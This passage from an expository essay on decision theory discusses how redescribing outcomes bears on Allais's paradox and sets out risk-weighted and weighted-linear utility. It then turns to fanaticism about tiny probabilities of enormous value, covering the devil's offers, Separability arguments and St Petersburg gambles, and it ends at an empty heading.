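We could test whether this describes her by asking what she would choose if a drug would make her forget having had a choice. If she would then switch to Gamble 2, the feeling of regret had put her off. If she would still take Gamble 1, she must either think it bad to have thrown away a fortune even when she doesn't know it, or have some reason that the redescription misses.

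### Broome's limit

Redescription is so flexible that the axioms may no longer rule out any preferences. We could label every outcome with the gamble it comes from, so that "nothing in Gamble 2" and "nothing in Gamble 4" count as different outcomes. If we then give all the outcomes of an agent's favourite gamble a utility of 4, those of the next a utility of 3, and so on, her ranking maximizes expected utility whatever it is and whatever probabilities we attribute to her. The philosopher Lara Buchak calls this the proliferation problem. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she argues that if redescription leaves too much open, we can attribute any probabilities we like to the agent, and if it leaves too little open, no consistent utilities fit her choices.

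In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed a limit on redescribing outcomes. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay. Maurice can avoid intransitivity by distinguishing staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Broome allows this only if it is rational to care about the difference. If cowardice is a good reason to think worse of staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, Maurice has four options to rank rather than three, and his preferences don't form a cycle.

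The same test applies to Allais's choices, and regret does not refute independence whichever way the test comes out. If it is rational to regret having thrown away a fortune, then winning nothing after throwing one away is a different outcome from merely winning nothing, and the choices are consistent with independence. If that regret is not rational, it does not justify the choices.

A supporter of Allais can reply that this overlooks reasons that don't concern any single outcome. She may like Gamble 1 because *every* outcome is good. That is a fact about the whole gamble, and she need not think that winning nothing is any worse in Gamble 2 than in Gamble 4. Broome's argument works only if every good reason for preferring a gamble must be reflected in the value of some outcome, and Allais and Buchak deny that it must.

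Broome's limit also makes the theory less purely formal. We can't apply the axioms until we know which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about, and the axioms don't specify those differences. This conflicts with the claim, often made by decision theorists, that the axioms test only whether preferences fit together and leave their content to the agent.

Constructivists, who define an agent's utilities by her preferences and often tie those preferences to choices, face a further difficulty. An agent can't choose between winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without it, because once she has turned down a sure fortune, she will regret winning nothing however it happens. She can tell us which she would prefer, but we can't check her answer by offering her both.

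A redescription would fit Allais's choices but fail Broome's test, however, if it relied on a mistake people make about losses. The philosopher James Joyce attributes the choices to two tendencies: people give losses more weight than equal gains, and the way a problem is presented affects what they count as a loss. Someone offered a sure fortune may start to think of it as already hers, so that winning nothing in Gamble 2 looks like losing it. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, agrees with Joyce that this combination is irrational.

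Buchak cites a small study by Oliver (2003) of people's reasons for such choices. He gave 38 people versions of Allais's problems with health outcomes instead of money, and 14 of them made Allais's choices. Only seven of the 14 gave reasons for both choices. Two of the seven gave reasons that suggest they weighted probabilities according to how good the outcomes were, two gave reasons of the kind Joyce describes, and three mixed the two. A single redescription would therefore probably misrepresent some people who make these choices.

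### Counting what would have happened otherwise

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) make redescription more systematic by borrowing the idea of potential outcomes from the statistics of cause and effect. For a patient who might get a new drug or the standard one, the potential outcomes are whether she would survive on each. A standard utility depends only on the treatment and what actually happens, while a counterfactual utility can also depend on what would have happened otherwise. A doctor can then treat killing a patient with the new drug as worse than letting one die by withholding it.

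If we count the decision and all its potential outcomes together as one enlarged outcome, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies without a new proof. An agent whose preferences over lotteries on enlarged outcomes obey the four axioms maximizes expected counterfactual utility.

Koch and colleagues apply the idea to a common ratio problem from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979). Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility function for money fits both choices. Koch and colleagues use a formula from the economist David Bell, in which an agent who gets y dollars when the other option would have given her z has a utility of

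y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)).

The number λ measures how strongly she feels regret. The formula adds at most 1 for having chosen the better option, but the penalty for having chosen the worse one grows exponentially. The formula predicts the observed choices if λ is at least 0.003 and the two gambles are independent, meaning that winning one doesn't change the chance of winning the other. But the result changes if a single draw decides both gambles. For example, 25 of 100 tickets might win under the $3,000 gamble, and 20 of those 25 might also win under the $4,000 gamble.

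| Option | Expected winnings | Value with independent draws | Value with a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 2,985 | 2,985 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,200 | 1,580 | 1,580 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 750 | −23,664 | 746 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 800 | −820 | 395 |

With a single draw, someone who takes the $3,000 gamble never misses out on the whole $4,000, so she has much less to regret and prefers it to the $4,000 gamble. Independence would require the same preference of someone who took the sure $3,000. Regret therefore cannot explain Allais's choices when people see both gambles on the same tickets, arranged as in Savage's table. Yet about 40% of MacCrimmon's business people made such choices even though a single draw decided both returns.

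The amount of regret is also hard to believe. With λ at 0.003, winning nothing when the other gamble would have paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. Even with λ at 0.0024, which is enough to produce the observed choices, missing the $4,000 is as bad as losing nearly $15,000.

Koch and colleagues also identify the axiom that would rule out such considerations. It requires indifference between two prospects that have the same decision, the same background facts (if any) about the person affected and the same chances of each actual outcome, even if they differ in what would have happened otherwise. Adding this axiom to the other four restores standard utilities. So anyone who thinks that regret is irrational, or that a doctor shouldn't distinguish between killing and failing to save, has to defend this fifth axiom.

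The other four axioms impose very little here. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil describe a counterfactual utility under which an agent prefers a 1-in-6 chance of death at Russian roulette to a 1-in-7 chance. She gets a utility of 1 if she takes the deadlier gamble and survives when the safer one would have killed her, and 0.5 if she takes the safer gamble and survives when the deadlier one would have killed her. If the gambles are statistically independent, the deadlier one has an expected utility of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the safer one 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42.

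Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers could be reasonable for a judge deciding whether to demand bail. Bail might prevent 14% of defendants from being arrested again but cause 12% to be arrested who otherwise wouldn't have been, and the judge may think it worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. They are right that the judge has a reason the roulette player lacks. But both the judge and the player obey the axioms, so we need something like Broome's limit to tell them apart.

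### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak instead gives up independence. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that expected utility theory accounts for how much people value outcomes and how likely they think those outcomes are, but not for differences in how much weight people give to what happens if things go badly.

Her rule starts from the worst outcome and adds up the improvements on it. If a gamble's utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

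REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The agent is sure of at least u₁. The formula weights each improvement on u₁ by r(P), where P is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and, like her utilities, is specific to the agent. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is less than p for every probability between 0 and 1, she is risk-averse. With r(p) = p², for instance, an improvement with a probability of 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4.

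Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, retell Buchak's treatment of Allais, which uses this r and utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| Gamble | Calculation | REU | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | certain to get 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

She chooses Gambles 1 and 4, the common pattern. In both choices, the riskier gamble gives her a 10% chance of a second unit of utility, which adds 0.10² = 0.01 to the gamble's value for her, but it lowers her chance of getting at least the first unit by one percentage point. A drop from 100% to 99% subtracts 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, more than the second unit adds, while a drop from 11% to 10% subtracts only 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021. This is a mathematical version of Allais's remark that chances can complement one another.

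Some other utilities give the same result. With the same r and a utility of 1 for the smaller prize, she makes Allais's choices whenever the larger prize has a utility between 1.21 and 2.99. Under expected utility theory, no utility for the larger prize would produce these choices.

Buchak's rule keeps completeness and transitivity and respects stochastic dominance, so it meets the standards that Allais set for rational people. It also keeps the part of the sure-thing principle that says changing an outcome two acts share doesn't affect their order, as long as the events rank the same way from worst to best under every act. In Savage's table, tickets 12 to 100 rank above ticket 1 in Gamble 2. Changing their prize from $500,000 to nothing puts them among the worst tickets, so this part of the principle no longer applies.

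### Pettigrew's redescription

Buchak's agent might be an expected-utility maximizer after all. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. According to Buchak, Pettigrew treats each outcome together with the gamble that leads to it as a new outcome. He then sets the new outcome's utility so that its utility times its probability equals what the original outcome contributes to the gamble's risk-weighted value.

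In Gamble 2, winning nothing gets a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, winning 100 million a weight of 0.99² − 0.10² = 0.9701, and winning 500 million a weight of 0.10² = 0.01. Each outcome's new utility is its weight divided by its probability, multiplied by its original utility. The last column repeats the calculation after subtracting 1 from all the original utilities, which only moves the zero point.

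| Outcome of Gamble 2 | Probability | Weight | Utility | New utility | New utility after moving zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0 | 0 | −1.99 |
| 100 million | 0.89 | 0.9701 | 1 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 500 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The expectation of the new utilities is 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2, or about 0.99, as it should be. Pettigrew's construction also avoids a problem that made Buchak doubt that this kind of redescription was possible. When two outcomes in a gamble have the same utility, the order in which they are listed is arbitrary, but in the version she considered, their new utilities depended on that order. Pettigrew combines such outcomes before he calculates their weight.

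But the new utilities are odd. Winning 500 million in Gamble 2 is worse than winning 100 million on the first scale and better on the other, although moving the zero point changes nothing about the agent's preferences. Buchak raises both objections, using an example of Pettigrew's. She concludes that Pettigrew's utilities can't track how an agent ranks fine-grained outcomes, if there is any fact about that. They mix how much the agent wants something with how the agent feels about risk.

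A constructivist can reply that the new numbers are only a way of describing choices. On that view, though, Pettigrew's redescription doesn't protect independence as applied to sums of money. It permits the same choices between Allais's gambles as Buchak's theory does, so accepting it means giving up the claim that independence rules those choices out. Broome's limit would protect independence better, because nobody has reason to think that 500 million francs is worth less than 100 million just because they were unlikely to win it.

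### Weighted-linear utility

Buchak's rule has a consequence that some people will find harder to accept than Allais's choices. Suppose that r(p) = p² and that the agent can have 1 unit of utility for certain or an even chance of 4 units or nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5² × 4 = 1 to her, so she is indifferent. If she lets a fair coin decide between the two options, she has a 1/4 chance of nothing, a 1/2 chance of 1 unit and a 1/4 chance of 4 units, which is worth

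0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75.

She finds the two options equally good but would give up utility to avoid deciding between them by coin flip. This violates betweenness, the principle that someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to randomizing between them.

Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, consider betweenness a compelling requirement of rationality. They also object that Buchak's theory and expected utility theory both require an agent to have the same attitude to risk for loose change as for millions. For example, if utility is proportional to money, an agent with r(p) = p² refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299, and must also refuse an even chance of losing one cent or winning 2.99 cents.

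They defend weighted-linear utility theory, an existing theory for which they offer a new normative interpretation. It gives each outcome a weight w as well as a utility u, and values a gamble at

WLU = (p₁w₁u₁ + … + pₙwₙuₙ) / (p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ).

A risk-averse agent gives bad outcomes larger weights than good ones. If all the weights are equal, they cancel out and leave expected utility. Because the weights depend on outcomes rather than probabilities, they can be nearly equal for small sums and very different for large ones.

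The theory permits Allais's choices if, for example, the prizes again have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, winning nothing has a weight of 12, and each other outcome has a weight of 1.

- Gamble 1 is worth 1.
- Gamble 2 is worth 1.09/1.11 ≈ 0.98.
- Gamble 3 is worth 0.11/10.79 ≈ 0.010.
- Gamble 4 is worth 0.20/10.90 ≈ 0.018.

To satisfy betweenness, the theory keeps a weaker form of independence. If A and B are equally good, mixing each with C in the same proportion may make one mixture better than the other. But for any proportion of A, there is a proportion of B that makes the mixtures equally good, and that proportion does not depend on C.

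In the coin example, suppose getting nothing has a weight of 3, while getting 1 unit and getting 4 units each have a weight of 1. The sure unit, A, and the even chance of 4 units or nothing, B, are then both worth 1, and so is a coin toss between them. However, A has a weight of 1 and B has an average weight of 2. An even chance of A or nothing is worth 0.25, and so is a 1/3 chance of B with nothing otherwise. If the alternative to A or B is 4 units instead of nothing, both mixtures are worth 2.5. B has twice A's weight, so its odds must be half as good for the mixtures to be worth the same. Under expected utility theory, the two options would always have the same weight, and ordinary independence would hold.

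The theory also has to keep weights from falling too fast as outcomes improve, or a better prize could make a gamble worse. For example, if 10 units and nothing each had a weight of 1, but 11 units had a weight of only 0.1, an even chance of 10 or nothing would be worth 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing only 1.

### The loss of a shortcut

One condition for blaming an axiom was that some rule without it should do better overall. The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects to Buchak's rule on practical grounds. According to Buchak, Briggs argues that people who follow the rule lose a valuable way of simplifying decisions, because they can no longer give part of an option a fixed value and use that value wherever the part occurs.

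Thoma and Weisberg give an example of the difficulty. A gamble has equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 units of utility. With r(p) = p², its value is (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. We might try to simplify it by first evaluating the part that gives 0 or 1. On its own, that part is an even chance of 1 unit, which is worth 1/4. Putting this back into the gamble leaves a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, with a value of

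1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9.

The shortcut gives the wrong answer. Under expected utility theory, the part is worth 1/2 and the whole gamble is worth 1 either way. So if someone has several investments whose contributions to her utility add up, she can work out the expected utility of one without knowing how the others will turn out. Under Buchak's rule, she has to consider every way they might turn out together. She also can't safely ignore the circumstances in which two options have the same result, the way Savage ignored tickets 12 to 100.

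Buchak accepts that people who follow her rule need to know more facts before they decide. She regards this as an advantage, because those facts bear on how risky an option is, and she maintains that such people can still simplify their decisions in natural ways. She is right that the extra information matters to someone who cares about overall risk. But people rarely have complete information about their options, so a rule that gives wrong answers when they leave something out is harder to follow.

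Weighted-linear utility suffers less from this problem. One can replace part of a gamble with a single outcome as long as one records that part's average weight as well as its value. For example, an even chance of 4 units or nothing can be replaced in any larger gamble by an outcome with a utility of 1 and a weight of 2. This takes two numbers where expected utility theory needs one, but neither number depends on the rest of the gamble. One still cannot safely ignore the circumstances in which two options give the same outcome, as Allais's choices show.

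### A fortune that isn't certain to help

Thoma and Weisberg turn this sensitivity to detail into an objection to Buchak's treatment of Allais. The prizes in her version are $1 million and $5 million. A million dollars is not a final outcome, because the winner may still fall ill, be sued or lose it all in a crash, and someone who wins nothing may still have a wonderful life. Buchak says her rule should apply to outcomes specified in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about, but the calculation that gives 1 for Gamble 1 treats the money as a final outcome.

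Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell curve centred on its old utility. The curves have a standard deviation of 0.2, which they consider generously small. At that spread, the agent sees less than a three-in-ten-million chance that her life without the million will turn out as well as she would normally expect it to with the million. Gamble 1 had appealed to her because it was certain, and it no longer is. With r(p) = p², it is now worth about 0.887, while Gamble 2 is worth about 0.900. Gamble 4 is still worth more than Gamble 3 (−0.073 compared with −0.079). She therefore chooses Gambles 2 and 4, as an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would.

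Thoma and Weisberg made her more risk-averse by replacing the square with higher powers. As the power rose, she came to prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 before she preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, so no power gave Allais's choices. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 do give them, but she would then have to see less than one chance in 10²³ of such a reversal of fortune. They also consider these levels of risk aversion extreme, since squaring already makes people turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. Allais's choices are common among ordinary people, so a theory shouldn't need such special assumptions to permit them.

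Buchak's first reply is that Thoma and Weisberg use the wrong numbers. She thinks that for most people the larger prize has less than twice the utility of the smaller one, and that the bell curves should be lopsided. Life with a million dollars will probably be very good, with a small chance of going badly, and life without it will probably be ordinary, with a small chance of going very well. If the larger prize has a utility of 1.3 and the curves are strongly lopsided, squaring the probabilities gives Allais's choices even with a spread of 0.17. Her agent then assigns a 0.3% chance to life without the million having a utility above 0.5, and the same chance to life with it having a utility below 0.5. The agent still thinks it very unlikely that she would be better off without the money, but no longer astronomically unlikely.

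However, a utility of 1.3 is near the bottom of the range that works. Even without any later risks, Gamble 4 is worth only 0.0130 to her and Gamble 3 is worth 0.0121, and she would choose Gamble 3 if the larger prize had a utility of 1.2. On Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the larger prize has 1.3 times the utility of the smaller one for someone who owns about $5,000. For someone who owns $340,000, it has about twice the utility, which is the figure that Thoma and Weisberg used. Buchak herself calls such assumptions speculative, because we don't know how most people who make Allais's choices think of the money.

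Buchak also replies that people should take a thought experiment as given. Someone asked whether to divert a runaway trolley can't answer that she would jump in front of it herself, and someone considering Allais's gambles should likewise treat a million dollars as simply a good outcome. If she does, her reasoning about the worst case makes sense, and Buchak's rule represents it. If she thinks about everything that might happen afterwards, that reasoning no longer fits the gambles, so we shouldn't expect the rule to support Allais's choices.

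This reply preserves the theoretical point by showing what kind of reasoning expected utility theory excludes, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose between real fortunes. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, reject both replies on technical and philosophical grounds. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that Buchak's rule recommends approximately what expected utility theory does if agents evaluate whole courses of action over time, as many decision theorists think they should. Buchak had already accepted in her book that, on some plausible assumptions, the two rules lead to much the same choices once every later risk is counted. If so, giving up independence in favour of her rule would change our judgments about idealized gambles much more than our actual choices.

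## Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Many people find it intolerable to sacrifice a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one, and switching to Buchak's rule would not avoid that sacrifice. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen compares a charity that saves one person for certain with a charity that has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. The second saves ten people in expectation. If utility is proportional to lives saved, expected utility theory implies that a donor should let the one person die to fund a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

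*Fanaticism* generalizes this verdict. It is the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is a payoff so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the sure good.

### Unbounded utility

If getting nothing has a utility of 0, a payoff y with probability p is better than a sure x just when pu(y) > u(x), that is, when u(y) > u(x)/p. Since p can be as small as we like, an expected-utility maximizer is fanatical if and only if her utilities have no upper limit. The axioms for prospects with finitely many outcomes do not determine whether utilities have an upper limit. The agent whose utility for saving lives never reaches 1 obeys all four axioms, yet she will not give up saving 1,000 lives for sure in exchange for a chance of 1 in 1,001 or less of saving any number of lives.

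But refusing one particular gamble doesn't make someone anti-fanatical. An agent with square-root utility also refuses the gamble with 10 billion lives, but she would give up the 1,000 sure lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 10¹⁵.

The intolerable verdict therefore counts against the axioms only when combined with an unbounded utility scale. On the given-value reading, the scale is often part of a moral theory. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that for a utilitarian, improving n lives is n times as good as improving one, so value has no upper limit. One can reject this view of value, or accept it and deny that utility must be proportional to value.

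Buchak's rule values a probability p of a payoff y at r(p)u(y). With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, but the gamble still ranks above a sure good if its payoff has more than a trillion times the utility. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that her rule, too, avoids fanaticism only if utility has an upper limit.

Sometimes the mistake is in the probabilities instead. In Pascal's Mugging, a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. One can reply that his promises become less credible the more he offers. If the chance that he will deliver n days falls at least as fast as 1/n, larger promises do not raise the expected number of days. This reply is reasonable in the stranger's case, but it doesn't work when an example stipulates the probability.

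The long-run argument for the rule doesn't support the fanatic either. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines that Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every 50 years. Tails means 50 years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth, and heads means an enormous number of happy planets. Even if Pascal accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of getting heads is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If utility is unbounded and there are enough planets, the rule requires him to accept every time. But the long-run argument supports whichever policy is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, which here is refusing.

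### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas show that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than a limit on utility, which most people would probably accept on its own. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%.

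| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 1/2 |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | just under 1/1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1/10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of prospects must have one of three unattractive features:

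- recklessness, their name for what is nearly the same as fanaticism
- timidity, which means that a slight cut in the chance of winning is sometimes too high a price for a larger prize, however large (but finite) the prize and however strictly we define "slight"
- non-transitivity, which means violating the transitivity axiom.

The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in payoff can always outweigh a slight cut in probability. A finite number of such trades can bring the probability from 1 down to any level above zero, and each trade is an improvement. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the first.

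To illustrate timidity, suppose that n more years of life have a utility of n/(n + 100) for you. You accept the first five trades, which bring you to a ticket for 100,000 years. The utility of that payoff is already slightly more than 0.999, and no payoff can reach 1, so no number of years could make up for another 0.1% cut in probability. You would refuse the sixth trade whether it offered a million years or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

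Someone who rejects transitivity can approve of every trade and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. But the devil could lay out all the tickets at once. If she prefers each ticket to the one before it and the first to the last, then whichever one she picks, she will prefer another. Beckstead and Thomas say that they are not inclined to reject transitivity, and they leave that option to others, chiefly the philosopher Larry Temkin.

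### Fanaticism from weaker principles

The devil's argument depends on an intuition about each trade, which an opponent can reject. Beckstead and Thomas therefore offer further support for the trades, and Russell (2021) reconstructs this support from two principles in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. According to More is Better, an option is better if it gives a much higher chance of many more happy lives. According to Separability, which option is better does not depend on what happens in distant places we cannot influence, or on our uncertainty about it. For simplicity, we assume that only the total number of happy lives matters.

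Suppose you can choose between a 0.999 probability of creating a million lives and a 0.001 probability of creating ten lives. Ten people will exist in a distant galaxy if and only if the first option would succeed.

| | Probability 0.999 | Probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Second option | 0 | 10 |
| Distant galaxy | 10 | 0 |
| First option and galaxy | 1,000,010 | 0 |
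| Second option and galaxy | 10 | 10 |

More is Better implies that the first option is better, and Separability implies that it remains better when we add the galaxy. So a 0.999 chance of 1,000,010 lives is better than ten lives for certain, which is the kind of trade the devil offers. The same argument justifies every later trade, and fanaticism then follows by transitivity.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson reaches the same conclusion from Separability and stochastic dominance, a principle that even Buchak's rule respects. Kosonen's essay gives a simpler version of his argument, which we can illustrate with small numbers. You choose between one life for certain and a 28% chance of four lives, and what happens on a distant planet is also uncertain.

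| | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe option and planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky option and planet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both totals range from one to four lives, and they have the same chance of two lives and the same chance of three. But the risky total has a 28% chance of four lives and a 24% chance of one, while the safe total has a 24% chance of four and a 28% chance of one. The risky total is therefore better by stochastic dominance, and by Separability the risky option is better on its own. With a million possible populations on the planet instead of three, the same reasoning implies that a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives is better than one life for certain. The argument can be extended to smaller probabilities by using a longer table.

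Neither argument uses expected utility or the independence axiom, so both arguments for fanaticism still apply to someone who rejects those assumptions. A non-fanatic who accepts transitivity and stochastic dominance has to reject Separability, and so accept that which option is better on Earth can depend on a planet she cannot affect.

Russell finds that Separability faces a problem anyway. Suppose someone tosses a dime until it lands heads and creates two lives if that takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Call this lottery W. Two other lotteries, X and Y, depend on the same dime tosses and on one toss of a penny. If the penny lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W does. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes.

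| | Penny heads, 1 toss | Penny heads, 2 tosses | Penny heads, 3 tosses | Penny tails, 1 toss | Penny tails, 2 tosses | Penny tails, 3 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on. W has the same chances of two, four, eight and so on, so it is better than either by stochastic dominance. By Separability, W on Earth and the same number of lives again in a distant galaxy must then be better than X on Earth and Y in the galaxy. But X and Y are linked so that together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W, so the two combinations create the same number of lives whatever happens.

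The arguments for fanaticism use only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, so a fanatic can restrict Separability to those. She then needs a reason for the restriction, because the idea that distant galaxies are irrelevant doesn't depend on how many outcomes a lottery has. Kosonen mentions a more promising restriction, which applies Separability only when the distant uncertainty is statistically independent of one's own options. This avoids Russell's contradiction, because his lotteries depend on the same dime, and it still implies fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance. Russell finds neither argument persuasive in its general form and doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

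### What St Petersburg gambles do to the axioms

Fanatics face a more serious difficulty, which goes back to the gamble that led Bernoulli to replace money with its logarithm. His solution works only if the sums of money grow slowly enough. If utility has no upper limit, we can offer prizes worth 2, 4, 8, 16 units of utility and so on, depending on how many tosses a fair coin takes to land heads. With Bernoulli's utility function, the first four prizes would bring a person's total wealth to about 7, 55, 2,981 and 8,900,000 ducats. Each prize adds 1 to the gamble's expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

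Such a St Petersburg gamble is better than any prize it can give. For example, a game that ends after ten tosses wins 1,024 units. If we cancelled all prizes after the 1,025th toss, the gamble would still have an expected utility of 1,025, and the full gamble is at least as good as that. Now suppose there are two separate St Petersburg gambles. They are equally good before anyone tosses a coin, yet whatever you won from the first, you would rather have the second gamble than your prize.

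Beckstead and Thomas show that this isn't unique to expected utility. On any fanatical theory, there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than some starting payoff, a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that gives each payoff with those chances is better than every one of its outcomes. Fanatics must therefore reject one of two principles. The first is that a prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens. The second is that a prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other.

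These gambles also violate an extension of the independence axiom. Let S be the St Petersburg gamble and S⁺ the same gamble with one unit added to every prize, so that S⁺ is clearly better. Every prize in S⁺ is finite, so S is better than each of them. If we replace every prize in S⁺ with a ticket for S, the holder ends up with S however the coin lands. By ordinary independence, replacing one prize this way is an improvement, and it seems natural to say the same of replacing infinitely many at once. But then S is better than S⁺, which is a contradiction. Kosonen credits Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs with a proof that fanaticism violates a principle of this kind, called countable independence.

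The same two gambles undercut another of Wilkinson's arguments, which appeals to what an agent would prefer after learning the fate of a distant planet. It relies on the principle that if A is not better than B whatever one learns, then A is not better than B beforehand. A fanatic violates this principle because she prefers S⁺ to S beforehand, but would prefer S whatever she learned about the prize in S⁺.

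Continuity fails as well. One unit of utility is better than nothing and worse than S, so continuity requires some mixture of S and nothing to be exactly as good as one unit. But a one-in-a-billion chance of S is better than one unit, because it would have an expected utility of 2 even if we cancelled all prizes after two billion tosses. The same is true of any other chance above zero, because we can always count enough tosses to bring its expected utility above 1.

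The theorem seems to conflict with a remark in Kosonen's thesis that the four axioms imply a bounded utility function, but what the axioms imply depends on which prospects they cover. They allow unbounded utility if they cover only prospects with finitely many outcomes. They rule it out if they also cover St Petersburg gambles and the agent respects dominance. So the fanatical verdict depends on a utility function that the axioms forbid when they apply to every prospect.

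A fanatic may answer that the axioms should cover only finite prospects, since nobody could pay out a St Petersburg gamble. But she would have to be certain of that. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that someone could pay, then an offer of the gamble gives her a one-in-a-trillion chance of it, which has infinite expected utility.

### Limiting utility

Bounding the utility function is the only response that keeps all four axioms for infinite prospects as well as finite ones. Someone who decides on the basis of her own ends can accept a bound fairly easily, because she need not value the 10⁵⁰th year of life as much as the first. A bound is harder to accept for someone who thinks that the value of lives simply adds up.

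Beckstead and Thomas argue that bounded utility makes the importance of helping people depend on remote history. If the universe already contains enough good to bring its value close to the upper limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty hardly improves it. In another of their cases, the citizens of a utopia believe that past generations lived equally well, but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. They can either modestly benefit everyone alive or take an option that benefits a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. Bounded utility may favor this long shot, because an extra benefit matters much more if the world is far from the limit.

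Bounding utility can also require extreme caution at ordinary probabilities. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years would bring you very close to the upper limit. Suppose also that you can choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With bounded utility, you should take the first bet to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

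Kosonen shows that a bounded theory, combined with the view that welfare adds up, sometimes prescribes prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose, for example, that one plan uses a coin toss to give two people either 10 units of welfare each or nothing. Another plan uses the toss to decide which of them gets 9 units and which gets nothing. Each person's expected welfare is 5 units under the first plan and 4.5 under the second. But if the social utility of a total welfare of n is n/(n + 10), the first plan's expected social utility is 0.33 and the second's is 0.47.

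A defender can reply that it is reasonable to want someone to be well off however the coin lands. That is a respectable moral aim, but each of the two people would choose the other plan for themselves.

### Ignoring small probabilities

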